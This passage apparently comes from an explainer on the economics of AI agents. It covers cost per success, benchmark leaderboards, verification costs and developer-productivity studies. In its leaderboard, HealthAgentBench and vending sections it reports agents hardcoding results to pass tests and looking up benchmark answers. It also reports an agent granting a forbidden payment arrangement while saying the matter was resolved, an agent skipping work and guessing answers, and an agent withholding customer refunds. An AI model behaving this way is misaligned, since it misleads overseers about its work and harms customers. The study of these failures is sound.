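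Erol and colleagues recommend excluding such agents from the comparison, charging for failed attempts, or requiring several successes in a row before counting a pass. Requiring successes in a row penalises low accuracy heavily. If a pass required six in a row, and the shop paid for all six attempts each time, A would cost about $64 per pass and B about $45.

A principal can also set the standard first and then compare costs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) adds a minimum accuracy and a cost ceiling to the frontier. If the shop requires 80% accuracy, A is excluded however cheap it is. This suits duties the shop isn't free to trade for savings, such as respecting its customers' legal rights. If the shop only put a price on errors, large enough savings could justify any number of wrongful refusals.

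### The strongest model or the cheapest suitable one?

Zellinger and Thomson advise anyone automating meaningful human work to use, in most cases, the most powerful model available. Erol and colleagues found that the most economical model depended on the task. Of the ten they tested, it was Llama 3.1 8B for adding two-digit numbers, DeepSeek-R1 for a broad set of competition maths problems and o3-mini for the AIME problems.

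The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The stronger model is worth its price when

extra cost per attempt ÷ reduction in error rate < price of error.

In the addition test, GPT-4o mini got 99.9% of the answers right, and o1 got all of them right at about 350 times the cost. Using o1 would make sense only if a wrong sum cost more than about $19, and that estimate depends on GPT-4o mini's single mistake in 1,024 attempts. On the graduate science questions, o1 was the most accurate model and among the most expensive, yet it had the lowest average cost, narrowly ahead of o3-mini. The alternative to a correct answer from the model was paying an expert $58, so a small gain in accuracy was worth a lot.

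Price is also a poor guide to accuracy. On the AIME problems, o3-mini was right 77% of the time at about 2 cents an attempt, while o1 was right 72.5% of the time at 52 cents.

The advice to use the strongest model assumes that each question costs 1 to 10 cents to run, which is tiny compared with human wages. The advice holds when mistakes are expensive and hard to catch, and the stronger model makes fewer of them on the given task. Long agent runs can cost far more. Each agent in the Kirgis study of AI research had a $3,000 budget for model usage, and at that scale a cheaper model can save a substantial amount.

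A cheap model also makes sense when a reliable, inexpensive test can catch its mistakes, because the principal can then retry the failures or pass them to something better. If a clerk takes over each recognised failure for $8, A averages $3.70 a claim and B averages $4.80.

Even without an outside test, a cheap model can screen the work if it is good at detecting its own mistakes. Zellinger and Thomson tested cascades, in which a first model answers when it is confident and otherwise passes the question to a stronger one. When delay cost little, using the strong model alone was usually better once an error cost more than $0.10. The exception was a cascade that began with Llama 3.1 405B. This model did worse than the smaller Llama when working alone but was much better at detecting its own mistakes, and its cascade beat the strong model in most cases for error costs up to $10,000.

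## What do tests that record cost show?

A principal can use these formulas only if someone has measured what the agents cost, but many published tests of AI agents report only accuracy. In 2024, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues argued in *AI Agents That Matter* that this had misled researchers. On a set of short programming problems, some elaborate agents were no more accurate than a model that was run again after a failed test, but cost far more. The same researchers then helped build a leaderboard that records both cost and accuracy.

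### Nine models on nine benchmarks

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* covers 21,730 attempts by agents using nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. The attempts cost about $40,000 in total. A single program ran all the agents and tracked their token use in the same way. Its cost figures use the prices of 24 September 2025, when a million input tokens cost $15 with Claude Opus 4.1 and 10 cents with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

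The most expensive run was on the cost-accuracy frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. In the other eight, a cheaper agent was at least as accurate.

Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the leaderboard's frontier of cost and accuracy most often, in seven benchmarks, but this is only a weak reason to choose it. The frontier starts at zero cost and zero accuracy, because a principal can always choose not to use an agent, and it leaves out any agent that a mixture of two others would beat. The first agent after that starting point is therefore always the one with the lowest cost per success, and a very cheap model can be that agent even with a low success rate.

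The frontier moves when prices change. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in only one benchmark with cost measured in dollars, but in three with cost measured in tokens. Someone reading an old leaderboard should therefore recalculate costs from the token counts and current prices.

Paying for more reasoning often did not improve accuracy. The researchers ran four models with less and with more reasoning, and in 21 of 36 comparisons the extra reasoning gave equal or lower accuracy. The paper's abstract says that extra reasoning reduced accuracy in most runs, but the 21 include ties. For Anthropic's models, the higher setting allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, so the result may not apply to much larger increases.

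The largest cost gap the paper highlights comes from Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites. Running it cost $171 for GPT-5 with a scaffold called SeeAct and $1,577 for Claude Sonnet 4 with one called Browser-Use. The second run cost about nine times as much, but accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Because the two agents differed in both model and scaffold, the comparison can't show which was responsible. Claude models did better with Browser-Use and OpenAI's with SeeAct, so a principal has to choose the model and scaffold together.

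### What the logs revealed

The researchers also used language models to search 1,634 logs from three of the benchmarks for specific behaviours, and checked a sample of the results by hand. In eight cases on a web-research benchmark, agents found the benchmark's answers online. In the scientific tasks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

Logs showed that some agents booking flights had paid with the wrong credit card. On the web benchmarks, an agent that declines to answer scores zero, the same as one that leaks a customer's card details.

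Some failures may not have been the agent's fault, since in about 40% of failed tasks it had met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. The researchers also found in the logs that one scaffold for the airline benchmark contained examples from the test itself, and they excluded its results.

Agents that checked their own work were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This suggests that self-checking may be worth its extra running cost, but checking may also be easier on easy tasks, where the agents would have succeeded anyway.

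### Succeeding every time

Newer models have since replaced those on the leaderboard. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 507 business tasks such as processing refunds, changing hotel bookings and updating insurance claims. A language model plays the customer. When the conversation ends, a program compares the company's records with the correct ones, and the tested model fails if it missed a change or made an extra one.

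In one task, a customer asked for more time to pay an overdue insurance bill. The agent looked up her history and found that she had already had two payment arrangements that year, the most the policy allowed. It granted a third anyway and told her the matter was resolved. Every tool had worked correctly, so a test that checked only for tool errors would have missed the failure.

Each model attempted every task 20 times, starting each time from a fresh copy of the records. If an agent has a chance *θ* of succeeding at a task, and its attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding *k* times in a row is

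*θ*^*k*.

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 12% chance of 20 successes in a row. At 99%, the chance is 82%. To have a 90% chance of 20 in a row, the agent needs a success rate of about 99.5%.

The calculation has to use each task's own success rate, not the average. GPT-5.4 passed 65.4% of its attempts. If its chance of passing had been 65.4% on every task, it would have passed a given task all 20 times about once in 5,000, so we would expect no such tasks among the 507. But it passed 128 tasks all 20 times, because it was nearly certain to succeed at some tasks and much less likely to succeed at others.

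| Model | Attempts passed | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks never passed | Cost per success | Cost per task passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 67 | $0.127 | $9.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 | $0.131 | $6.80 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 | $0.291 | $7.45 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 | $0.475 | $13.30 |

The last column shows the cost of all 10,140 attempts divided by the number of tasks the model passed every time. GPT-5.6 Sol has the lowest cost per success of the 18 models but ranks third on this measure, while GPT-6 Astra rises from eighth to second. These figures are useful only for comparison, because they depend on the number of attempts. Doubling the attempts would roughly double the cost and could lower, but not raise, the number of tasks passed every time.

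Astra was the more predictable of the two middle models in the table. It either always passed or always failed about three-quarters of the tasks, compared with about a third for GPT-5.4. A shop using Astra could find out which kinds of request it handles and give the rest to a clerk. With GPT-5.4, the same request might succeed one day and fail the next, so the shop would have to check more of its results.

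GPT-5.4's variability would help if the shop could easily recognise failures and start again. It passed 91% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, while Astra passed 71%. But a real shop can't start each attempt with a fresh copy of its records. Li and colleagues examined almost 80,000 failed attempts by 12 models and found unintended changes to the records in 43% of them. In 81%, the agent had used a tool that changes records and then ended the conversation normally, so the failure could easily be mistaken for finished work.

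An agent that passes a task 20 times out of 20 could still have a true success rate as low as 84%, by the Wilson method. Li and colleagues say that their results do not certify future reliability.

Their headline percentages for repeated success are also hard to compare. The stated method raises each task's observed success rate to the 20th power and averages the results, so a task passed 19 times out of 20 counts as 0.36 of a task. This gives GPT-5.4 a score of 30.6%, although it passed only 25.2% of tasks every time. Claude Opus 5's published 47.5% equals the share of tasks it passed every time, so the counts in the table are a fairer basis for comparison.

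The costs are estimates based on token use and list prices on 20 September 2026. They leave out the infrastructure, the checking program and any damage from wrong results. The simulated customers were always cooperative, and each model ran at a medium reasoning setting if it had one. A shop with angry customers, or one willing to pay for more reasoning, might get a different ranking.

### What the last few successes cost

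An average cost per success can hide how much the last few successes cost. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave six agents one attempt at each of 75 medical tasks, including correcting X-ray reports, finding tumours in tissue images and searching patient records for errors. Three agents were on the cost-accuracy frontier.

| Agent | Tasks passed | Cost of all 75 tasks | Cost per success | Cost of each extra success over the row above |
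|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 31 | $119.65 | $3.86 | |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 38 | $136.15 | $3.58 | $2.36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43 | $353.89 | $8.23 | $43.55 |

Opus 5.5 costs $8.23 per success on average, but replacing Sonnet 5.5 with it costs $217.74 more and gains only five successes, or $43.55 per additional success. The switch is worthwhile if avoiding a failure is worth more than $43.55. Avoiding a missed tumour is surely worth more than that to a hospital, but avoiding an error in an internal research table may not be.

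The five extra successes could be partly luck, because each agent tried each task only once. The Wilson interval for the success rate is 46% to 68% for Opus 5.5 and 40% to 62% for Sonnet 5.5. If Opus 5.5's true advantage were only two tasks in 75, each extra success would cost about $109.

GPT-6 Sol would not be on the stricter frontier that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard uses. A principal with $119.65 could give Sonnet 5.5 a random 88% of the tasks, leave the rest undone, and expect about 33 successes instead of 31.

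The totals also combine very different kinds of work. Opus 5.5 passed nine of the ten tasks on selecting tumour areas in tissue images, but no agent passed more than three of the ten tasks on CT scans. A hospital that wanted help with CT scans would learn little from the overall score.

### The same model in different scaffolds

Several studies from 2026 keep the model the same and change the scaffold. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) compares three open-source scaffolds on 50 coding tasks. Success rates differed by no more than 8 percentage points, which could be chance with so few tasks, but the number of tokens per solved task differed 40-fold. Switching to a newer model changed token use by a factor of 1.3 at most. Part of the waste came from OpenCode, a scaffold that called the model about twice per task without taking any action. A person supervising the agent also has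 to spend time reading these idle calls to make sure they did no damage.

*System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) also reports large differences in cost and small ones in accuracy, on 100 tasks. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment-banking work, the OpenHands scaffold cost 110% more than OpenCode with the same model, GPT-5.2. OpenHands also took longer, mainly because its agents planned poorly and recovered badly from errors. One agent in the study made more than 130 tool calls in 50 minutes, many of them repeated searches for companies no longer listed on the stock exchange.

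OpenCode was therefore cheaper in one study and wasteful in another. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compares AI developers' own coding scaffolds with a neutral one that works with any developer's models, and concludes that it is not yet settled which kind costs more. At list prices, the neutral scaffold cost 1.2 to 1.6 times as much per solved task, but billing records left it unclear which cost more for Anthropic's models. The paper recommends that users choose a scaffold based on their own mix of tasks and their own bills.

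Changing the scaffold can have a large effect on accuracy if the original one does very little. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, Moghe and Chin (2026) tested an inexpensive model, DeepSeek V3.2, on 400 visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The model has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. With a single call per puzzle, the model solved 15.5%.

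Moghe and Chin then built a scaffold in which several agents look for the rule and another writes a program to apply it. The scaffold tests the program on the example pairs. This scaffold solved 57.5% of the puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved if either of two submitted answers was right. The coding studies found much smaller differences in accuracy, possibly because the scaffolds they compared already let the model use tools and respond to errors.

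### How the result depends on the budget

Moghe and Chin's results also show that each extra success costs more as the budget rises. The scaffold that solved 57.5% of the puzzles cost $0.25 per puzzle, or $0.43 per success. A more elaborate version, which could look for a new rule when its program failed on the examples, solved 67.25% at $0.62 per puzzle. It spent another $0.37 on every puzzle to solve an extra 9.75 puzzles in every 100, so each additional success cost about $3.80.

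Spending on more agents to look for the rule raised accuracy more than spending on more programs written from the same set of ideas. Moghe and Chin found that the first scaffold was already good at picking the best of its candidate programs, and that its failures came from having no correct candidate.

The spending limit in a test can change which agent ranks higher. Suppose one refund agent resolves 50% of disputed claims when it can spend $0.20 on each, and does no better with more money. Another resolves 30% with a limit of $0.20 but 70% with a limit of $1. The first agent ranks higher if the test stops every attempt at $0.20, but the second ranks higher if the limit is $1. A success rate should therefore be published with the spending limit that applied, and a shop should run its own test at the limit it intends to use.

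Published tests often have limits of this kind. In *Harness or Model?*, the neutral scaffold reached its limit more often than the developers' own scaffolds did, so it might have succeeded at some of the tasks it failed if it had been given more time or tokens. Li and colleagues capped each model reply at 4,096 tokens, which may have disadvantaged models that need to reason at length. Researchers' budgets also limit what they test. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard has no result for Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because the researchers estimated that the test would cost about $20,000.

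### Do agents economise when asked to?

A principal could also tell the agent to keep its costs down. In *CostBench*, a test published in 2025, agents have to find the cheapest way to complete travel-planning tasks using tools that each have a price. Some tools combine several steps at a single price, so the agent has to compare sequences of tools. On the hardest tasks, GPT-5 found the cheapest sequence less than 75% of the time. When tools stopped working or prices changed partway through, performance fell by about a further 40%.

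CostBench measures whether an agent can plan with known prices, not whether it will avoid wasting its own tokens. An agent that always picks the cheapest tool may still read the same file three times, as some coding agents do.

Agents can also save effort by skipping part of the work. One part of HealthAgentBench has 51 questions about patient records. Claude Opus 5 answered 48 correctly when it received them in five separate tasks, but only 27 when it received them all in one. In the combined task, it skipped 24 of the calculations and filled in the answers that appeared most often in the training examples. Its successor, Opus 5.5, divided the combined task among four subagents (further copies of the model) and answered all 51 correctly.

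Liu and colleagues do not report any instruction to save effort in this task, so a shop that tells its refund agent to use fewer tokens should check where the savings come from. Looking up each order once instead of five times would be a real saving, but if the agent guessed the outcome of disputed claims, the lower model bill would be offset by rework and harm.

### When profit is the score

Business simulations score an agent on the money it makes, so they don't need to set a separate price for each mistake. In the original Vending-Bench, published by Andon Labs in 2025, an agent started with $500 and had to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee for its vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of about $2,200 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, but it lost money in its worst run. In another run, it treated the business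 as closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

A profit figure reflects some things that a success rate misses. It combines hundreds of decisions and weights each by its effect on the business, so selling a popular drink below cost for a month reduces profit more than one badly written email. Profit is also lower when an agent makes sensible decisions for weeks and then stops working, as some did in Vending-Bench.

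However, the figure includes money the business owed to others, such as the refunds that Claude Opus 5 withheld in the 2026 vending-machine tests. Claude Opus 5 paid customers about $646 less than GPT-5.6 Sol did. That is less than 6% of its average balance in the contest it won, so nobody could have told from the balance alone that it was withholding refunds.

Vending-Bench 2 stops after a year, so an agent's profit is unaffected if its customers would have stopped coming in the second year. Profit also depends on luck and on competitors' behaviour, so one good run is weak evidence that an agent can manage a business.

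In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same idea with a real shop. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers over the company's messaging system, while people from Andon restocked the shelves. Staff talked it into discounts and free items, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15 online. The small shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800.

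The loss showed that the agent was doing the job badly, but Anthropic had to read the agent's messages to find out why. In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave the agent better tools for tracking what it had paid for stock, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting to a customer. Weeks in which the shop lost money became rare. Anthropic considered the checks one of the most useful changes, although they meant higher prices and longer waits for customers.

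The agent still needed supervision despite the better accounts. It was ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed price in the future until a staff member pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Because the staff member stepped in, the mistake never affected the shop's profits. The profits also don't reflect the staff time spent supervising the agent.

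## What does it cost to check the agent's work?

The profits of Anthropic's shop leave out the staff time spent checking the agent's work. Economists count this kind of monitoring as an agency cost. It can determine whether delegating is worthwhile, because a person's check may cost far more than the agent's attempt.

### When one attempt is worth making

Suppose the principal lets the agent try once, checks the result, and has a person do the task if the result is bad. Assume for now that the check is perfect, so it catches every bad result and never rejects a good one. Let *C* be the running cost of an attempt, *V* the checking cost, *R* the success rate, and *H* the cost of having a person do the task. The principal always pays *C* and *V*, and also pays *H* when the attempt fails, so the expected cost is

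*C* + *V* + (1 − *R*)*H*.

Doing the task without the agent costs *H*. Subtracting (1 − *R*)*H* from both sides shows that delegating is cheaper when

*C* + *V* < *RH*.

The right-hand side is the human work that the agent saves on average.

Agent A costs $0.50 an attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, while agent B costs $4 and succeeds 90% of the time. A clerk can settle an ordinary disputed refund for $8, so paying $10 to check an agent's answer would never be worthwhile. But if a trade customer disputes a whole year of deliveries, the clerk would need two hours, or $60, to settle the claim, and a colleague could check an agent's answer in 20 minutes for $10. Delegating such a claim is well worth it if A and B succeed as often as before. If a claim takes the clerk only half an hour and the check still costs $10, neither agent is worth using.

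| Cost of the task when a person does it | Expected cost with A | Expected cost with B |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | $34.50 | $20.00 |
| $15 | $16.50 | $15.50 |

Dividing *C* + *V* by *R* gives the break-even point. A is worth trying on tasks that cost more than $17.50 when a person does them, and B on tasks that cost more than $15.56.

### Trying again after a failure

The principal could instead run the agent again after each failure. Every attempt then needs its own check, so the expected cost of a success is

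(*C* + *V*)/*R*.

If checks are free, this equals the earlier cost per success, and A is far cheaper than B. But A needs an average of 1.67 checks per success and B needs 1.11, so B becomes cheaper once a check costs more than $6.50. At $10 a check, a success costs $17.50 with A and $15.56 with B.

These are also the break-even points for a single attempt. If the first attempt is worth making, a second is too, as long as the agent is just as likely to succeed. Usually it is less likely to, because the tasks it fails tend to be the hard ones. In the earlier mix of half easy claims (90% success for A) and half hard ones (30%), a claim that A has failed once is hard with probability 0.875, and A's chance of success drops from 60% to 37.5%. A second attempt is then worthwhile only if having a person do the task costs more than $28.

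### When the check misses errors

Now let the check catch only a share *k* of bad results, and let *P* again be the price of an undetected error. The expected cost of one attempt, with a person redoing the failures that the check catches, becomes

*C* + *V* + (1 − *R*)[*kH* + (1 − *k*)*P*].

Suppose the check catches 70% of bad results and a missed error costs $200. On the $60 task, the expected cost rises from $34.50 to $51.30 with A, but only from $20 to $24.20 with B, because B makes fewer errors. If the clerk makes no mistakes, giving the task to the clerk costs less than using A when a missed error costs more than about $270, and less than using B when it costs more than about $1,390.

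A check can also reject good work. If it rejected 5% of good results, redoing them would add $1.80 to the cost of using A and $2.70 to the cost of using B.

Retries don't remove the errors that the check misses. With this check, one in six accepted results from A is still wrong, compared with about one in 30 from B. When an error costs $200, B is cheaper than A even if the check is free, so the $6.50 threshold no longer applies.

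The same formula shows whether to check at all. Without a check, one attempt costs *C* + (1 − *R*)*P*, so checking lowers the cost only when

*V* < (1 − *R*)*k*(*P* − *H*).

In the example, the right-hand side is $39.20 for A and $9.80 for B. A $10 check on A is clearly worthwhile, while B is slightly cheaper without one. The better an agent is, the fewer errors each check finds and the less the check is worth. But a shop that stopped checking B altogether wouldn't notice if B got worse. The shop also needs to count harm to customers in *P*, or it will check too little.

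### Expert review in GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used the one-attempt formula to estimate what AI models could save on professional work. GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark with tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and finance. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which.

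An expert needed 404 minutes on average to do one of these tasks, which came to $361 at median wages. Reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes, or $86. GPT-5's running cost was only about $0.76, and experts preferred its work to the human's 39% of the time. If an expert lets GPT-5 try once, reviews the result and does the task personally unless the model wins, the expected cost is

0.76 + 86 + 0.61 × 361 = $307.

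The human cost of $361 is 1.18 times this, so using GPT-5 saves about 15%.

| Model | Win rate | Human cost ÷ model's running cost | Human cost ÷ cost with one try, review and redo | Human cost ÷ cost with retries until success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

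GPT-4o looks more than 5,000 times cheaper than a person before review, but using it costs more than not using a model once review and rework are included. At these prices, even a free model would have to win about 24% of the time to cover the $86 cost of review.

Better models than these can save more, but the cost of expert review limits the savings. A model with GPT-5's running cost and a 70% win rate would make the work about 1.9 times cheaper with one try. Even if the model won every time, the work would be only about 4.2 times cheaper, unless experts could review its output faster.

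These estimates may be too low because, under the formula, the expert redoes any work that doesn't beat the human version, even if it is good enough to use. A second set of experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost and rated only about 29% of its submissions bad or catastrophic. If the expert redid only those, the work would be about 2.4 times cheaper. The second set also preferred GPT-5's version on 23% of these tasks, which shows that expert review isn't the perfect check assumed in the formula.

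Other omissions make the estimates too high. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Experts rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's losing submissions catastrophic, or up to 1.8% of all its work. If reviewers missed all of these, an average loss of about $3,300 each would cancel the saving from a single try. The tasks also came with full instructions, which someone in a real office would have to spend time writing. GPT-5 did worse with shorter prompts that left it to work out the context.

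### A worker who decides how much to check

The rule so far assumes that whoever checks the work also bears the loss from a missed error. In a company, the checker is often an employee who bears only part of that loss. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, ICML 2026) models what such an employee would choose.

The worker chooses a probability *d* of giving the task to an AI system and an amount of effort *s* to spend on verifying the result. That effort detects an AI error with probability *φ*(*s*), which rises more and more slowly as effort increases. A worker who finds an error redoes the task. If the worker succeeds with probability *p* and the AI system with probability *q*, the overall chance of success is

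(1 − *d*)*p* + *d*[*q* + (1 − *q*)*φ*(*s*)*p*].

Success and failure matter to both the worker and the institution, but usually more to the institution. The institution also bears only part of the burden of the worker's effort.

For a given amount of checking, each equal increase in *d* changes the worker's payoff by the same amount. The worker therefore does best by always delegating or never delegating, which leaves three options: doing the task by hand, delegating without checking, and delegating with some checking. A small change in ability can move a worker abruptly between them.

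The paper's default figures show how a choice that suits the worker can hurt the institution. Success is worth 14 more than failure to the worker and 26 more to the institution. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI system 65%. Suppose that the effort of doing the task by hand is a loss of 2 to the worker, of which the institution bears 30%, and that the AI system costs nothing to run.

Delegating without checking lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points. The worker loses 1.4 as a result but saves 2 in effort, for a net gain of 0.6. The institution loses 2.6 and saves only 0.6, for a net loss of 2.

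| What the worker does | Chance of success | Payoff to the worker | Payoff to the institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works by hand | 75% | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| Delegates without checking (weak verifier's choice) | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates and checks (strong verifier's choice) | 84% | 4.6 | 9.4 |

The weak verifier in the table would catch only 17% of the AI system's errors even with full effort. That effort would cost 1 and bring the worker a benefit of only about 0.5, so the worker skips it, although the institution would gain 0.8. The strong verifier catches 71% of errors with about 60% of full effort, which leaves both the worker and the institution better off.

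In this model, a better AI system can also lead to worse work. Suppose another weak verifier has an effort cost of 1.2 for doing the task by hand. If the AI system succeeds 65% of the time, this worker prefers to do the task by hand. If the system's success rate rises to 67%, the worker delegates without checking, and the success rate of the finished work drops from 75% to 67%.

Huang and colleagues consider several remedies, including training workers to verify, paying them more for success, and rewarding verification directly where the institution can observe it. Paying for success can cost more than it recovers. The weak verifier in the table would need a bonus of at least 6 per success to go back to working by hand. At a 75% success rate, that would cost the institution 4.5 on average to recover a loss of 2.

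The model shows that careless delegation can be rational, but not how common it is. Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases, counting a reading as correct only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. The clinician was right 44.7% of the time alone and 39.5% with the AI system's output, and took about a third less time with it. The system alone was right 36.8% of the time. This fits the model's prediction of faster but worse work, though the drop in accuracy was only two cases. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as a way to fit the model to data, not as a test of it.

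### METR's trials with experienced developers

A randomised trial can measure how AI assistance affects total working time, including time spent checking. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 developers and 246 tasks. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed real tasks that needed doing, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

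Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Screen recordings show that they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they often spent time getting and checking a suggestion and then had to do the work anyway.

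Because the researchers randomly chose which tasks allowed AI, the trial is good evidence that these tools slowed these developers down on this work. It doesn't show that checking alone caused the slowdown. Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible causes and found evidence for five, including the AI's low reliability and the developers' deep knowledge of their own code. They warn against applying the result to unfamiliar code or new projects, and they expect more reliable AI systems to do better.

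The result is now mainly of historical interest. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Some ran several agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates, but calls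 the data very weak evidence of how much larger.

Asking people directly doesn't settle the question. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported a median speed-up of 3 times but said the value of their work had risen only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff reported the smallest increases in value, possibly because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

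### What happens when reviewers can't keep up

A trial of individual tasks can't show what happens when a whole company produces code faster than its staff can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, and merging it adds it to the shared code.

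By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Some of that increase may not have been due to AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. About 12% came when a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use.

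The company's total number of pull requests more than tripled, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company kept up mostly by checking less of the work by hand.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

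Average monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also rose, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold, not counting the cost of reviewers' time.

The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed about the same. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The stable share doesn't show that the skipped reviews were worthless, because some defects take months to appear, and others make code harder to maintain without anyone undoing the change. In terms of the delegation rule, the company put less effort into checking each change, but nobody measured how many more errors got through.

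The size of the productivity gain is less certain than its direction, because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. The simplest method gives an average gain of 42% over all the months after adoption. Two methods that compare adopters only with colleagues who hadn't yet adopted give 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry, since this company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. The figures on review describe the whole company before and after, with no other company for comparison.

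*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers far more organisations (224) but records only how often people reviewed code. People reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests, and the rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for most of it.

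### Far more code, slightly more software

Review is one of several steps between writing code and giving users a working product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured AI's effect on several of these steps, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI in the same year might have been using it privately.

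Together, autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents raised the number of commits (sets of changes that developers save as they work) by 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and the number of releases (packaged versions meant for users) rose by only 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the human work that remains at each step, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one step and the human effort at the next, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. With that elasticity, and equal weights for code *x* and human effort *h*, output is proportional to

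(½*x*⁻³ + ½*h*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If code and review both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, but the example shows why cheaper attempts do little for a principal whose reviewers are already fully occupied.

Developers may adopt an AI tool just as they begin a busy period, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and ran the same analysis on tools without AI. Matching can't rule this out completely, because the data don't include developers' plans. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, and it counts releases without measuring their quality.

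Demirer and colleagues looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, to see whether people used the extra software. The number of new apps had grown in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. The new apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data can't show which.

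## Is the AI agent cheaper than a person?

A principal choosing between an AI agent and a person needs to know what each would deliver for the same money, not just that AI tools can produce extra code or apps cheaply. The better choice can depend on the budget. An agent may do better than a person on a $100 budget but worse on a $10,000 one.

### Two curves and five measures

Suppose the shop wants its website to load faster. A programmer who charges $50 an hour cuts the loading time by 1% for every $100 spent. An AI agent finds the easy improvements quickly and then slows down. If *x* is the amount spent in dollars, the percentage cuts are

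programmer: *x*/100; agent: 0.4√*x*.

| Spending | Cut by the programmer | Cut by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1% | 4% |
| $400 | 4% | 8% |
| $1,600 | 16% | 16% |
| $3,600 | 36% | 24% |

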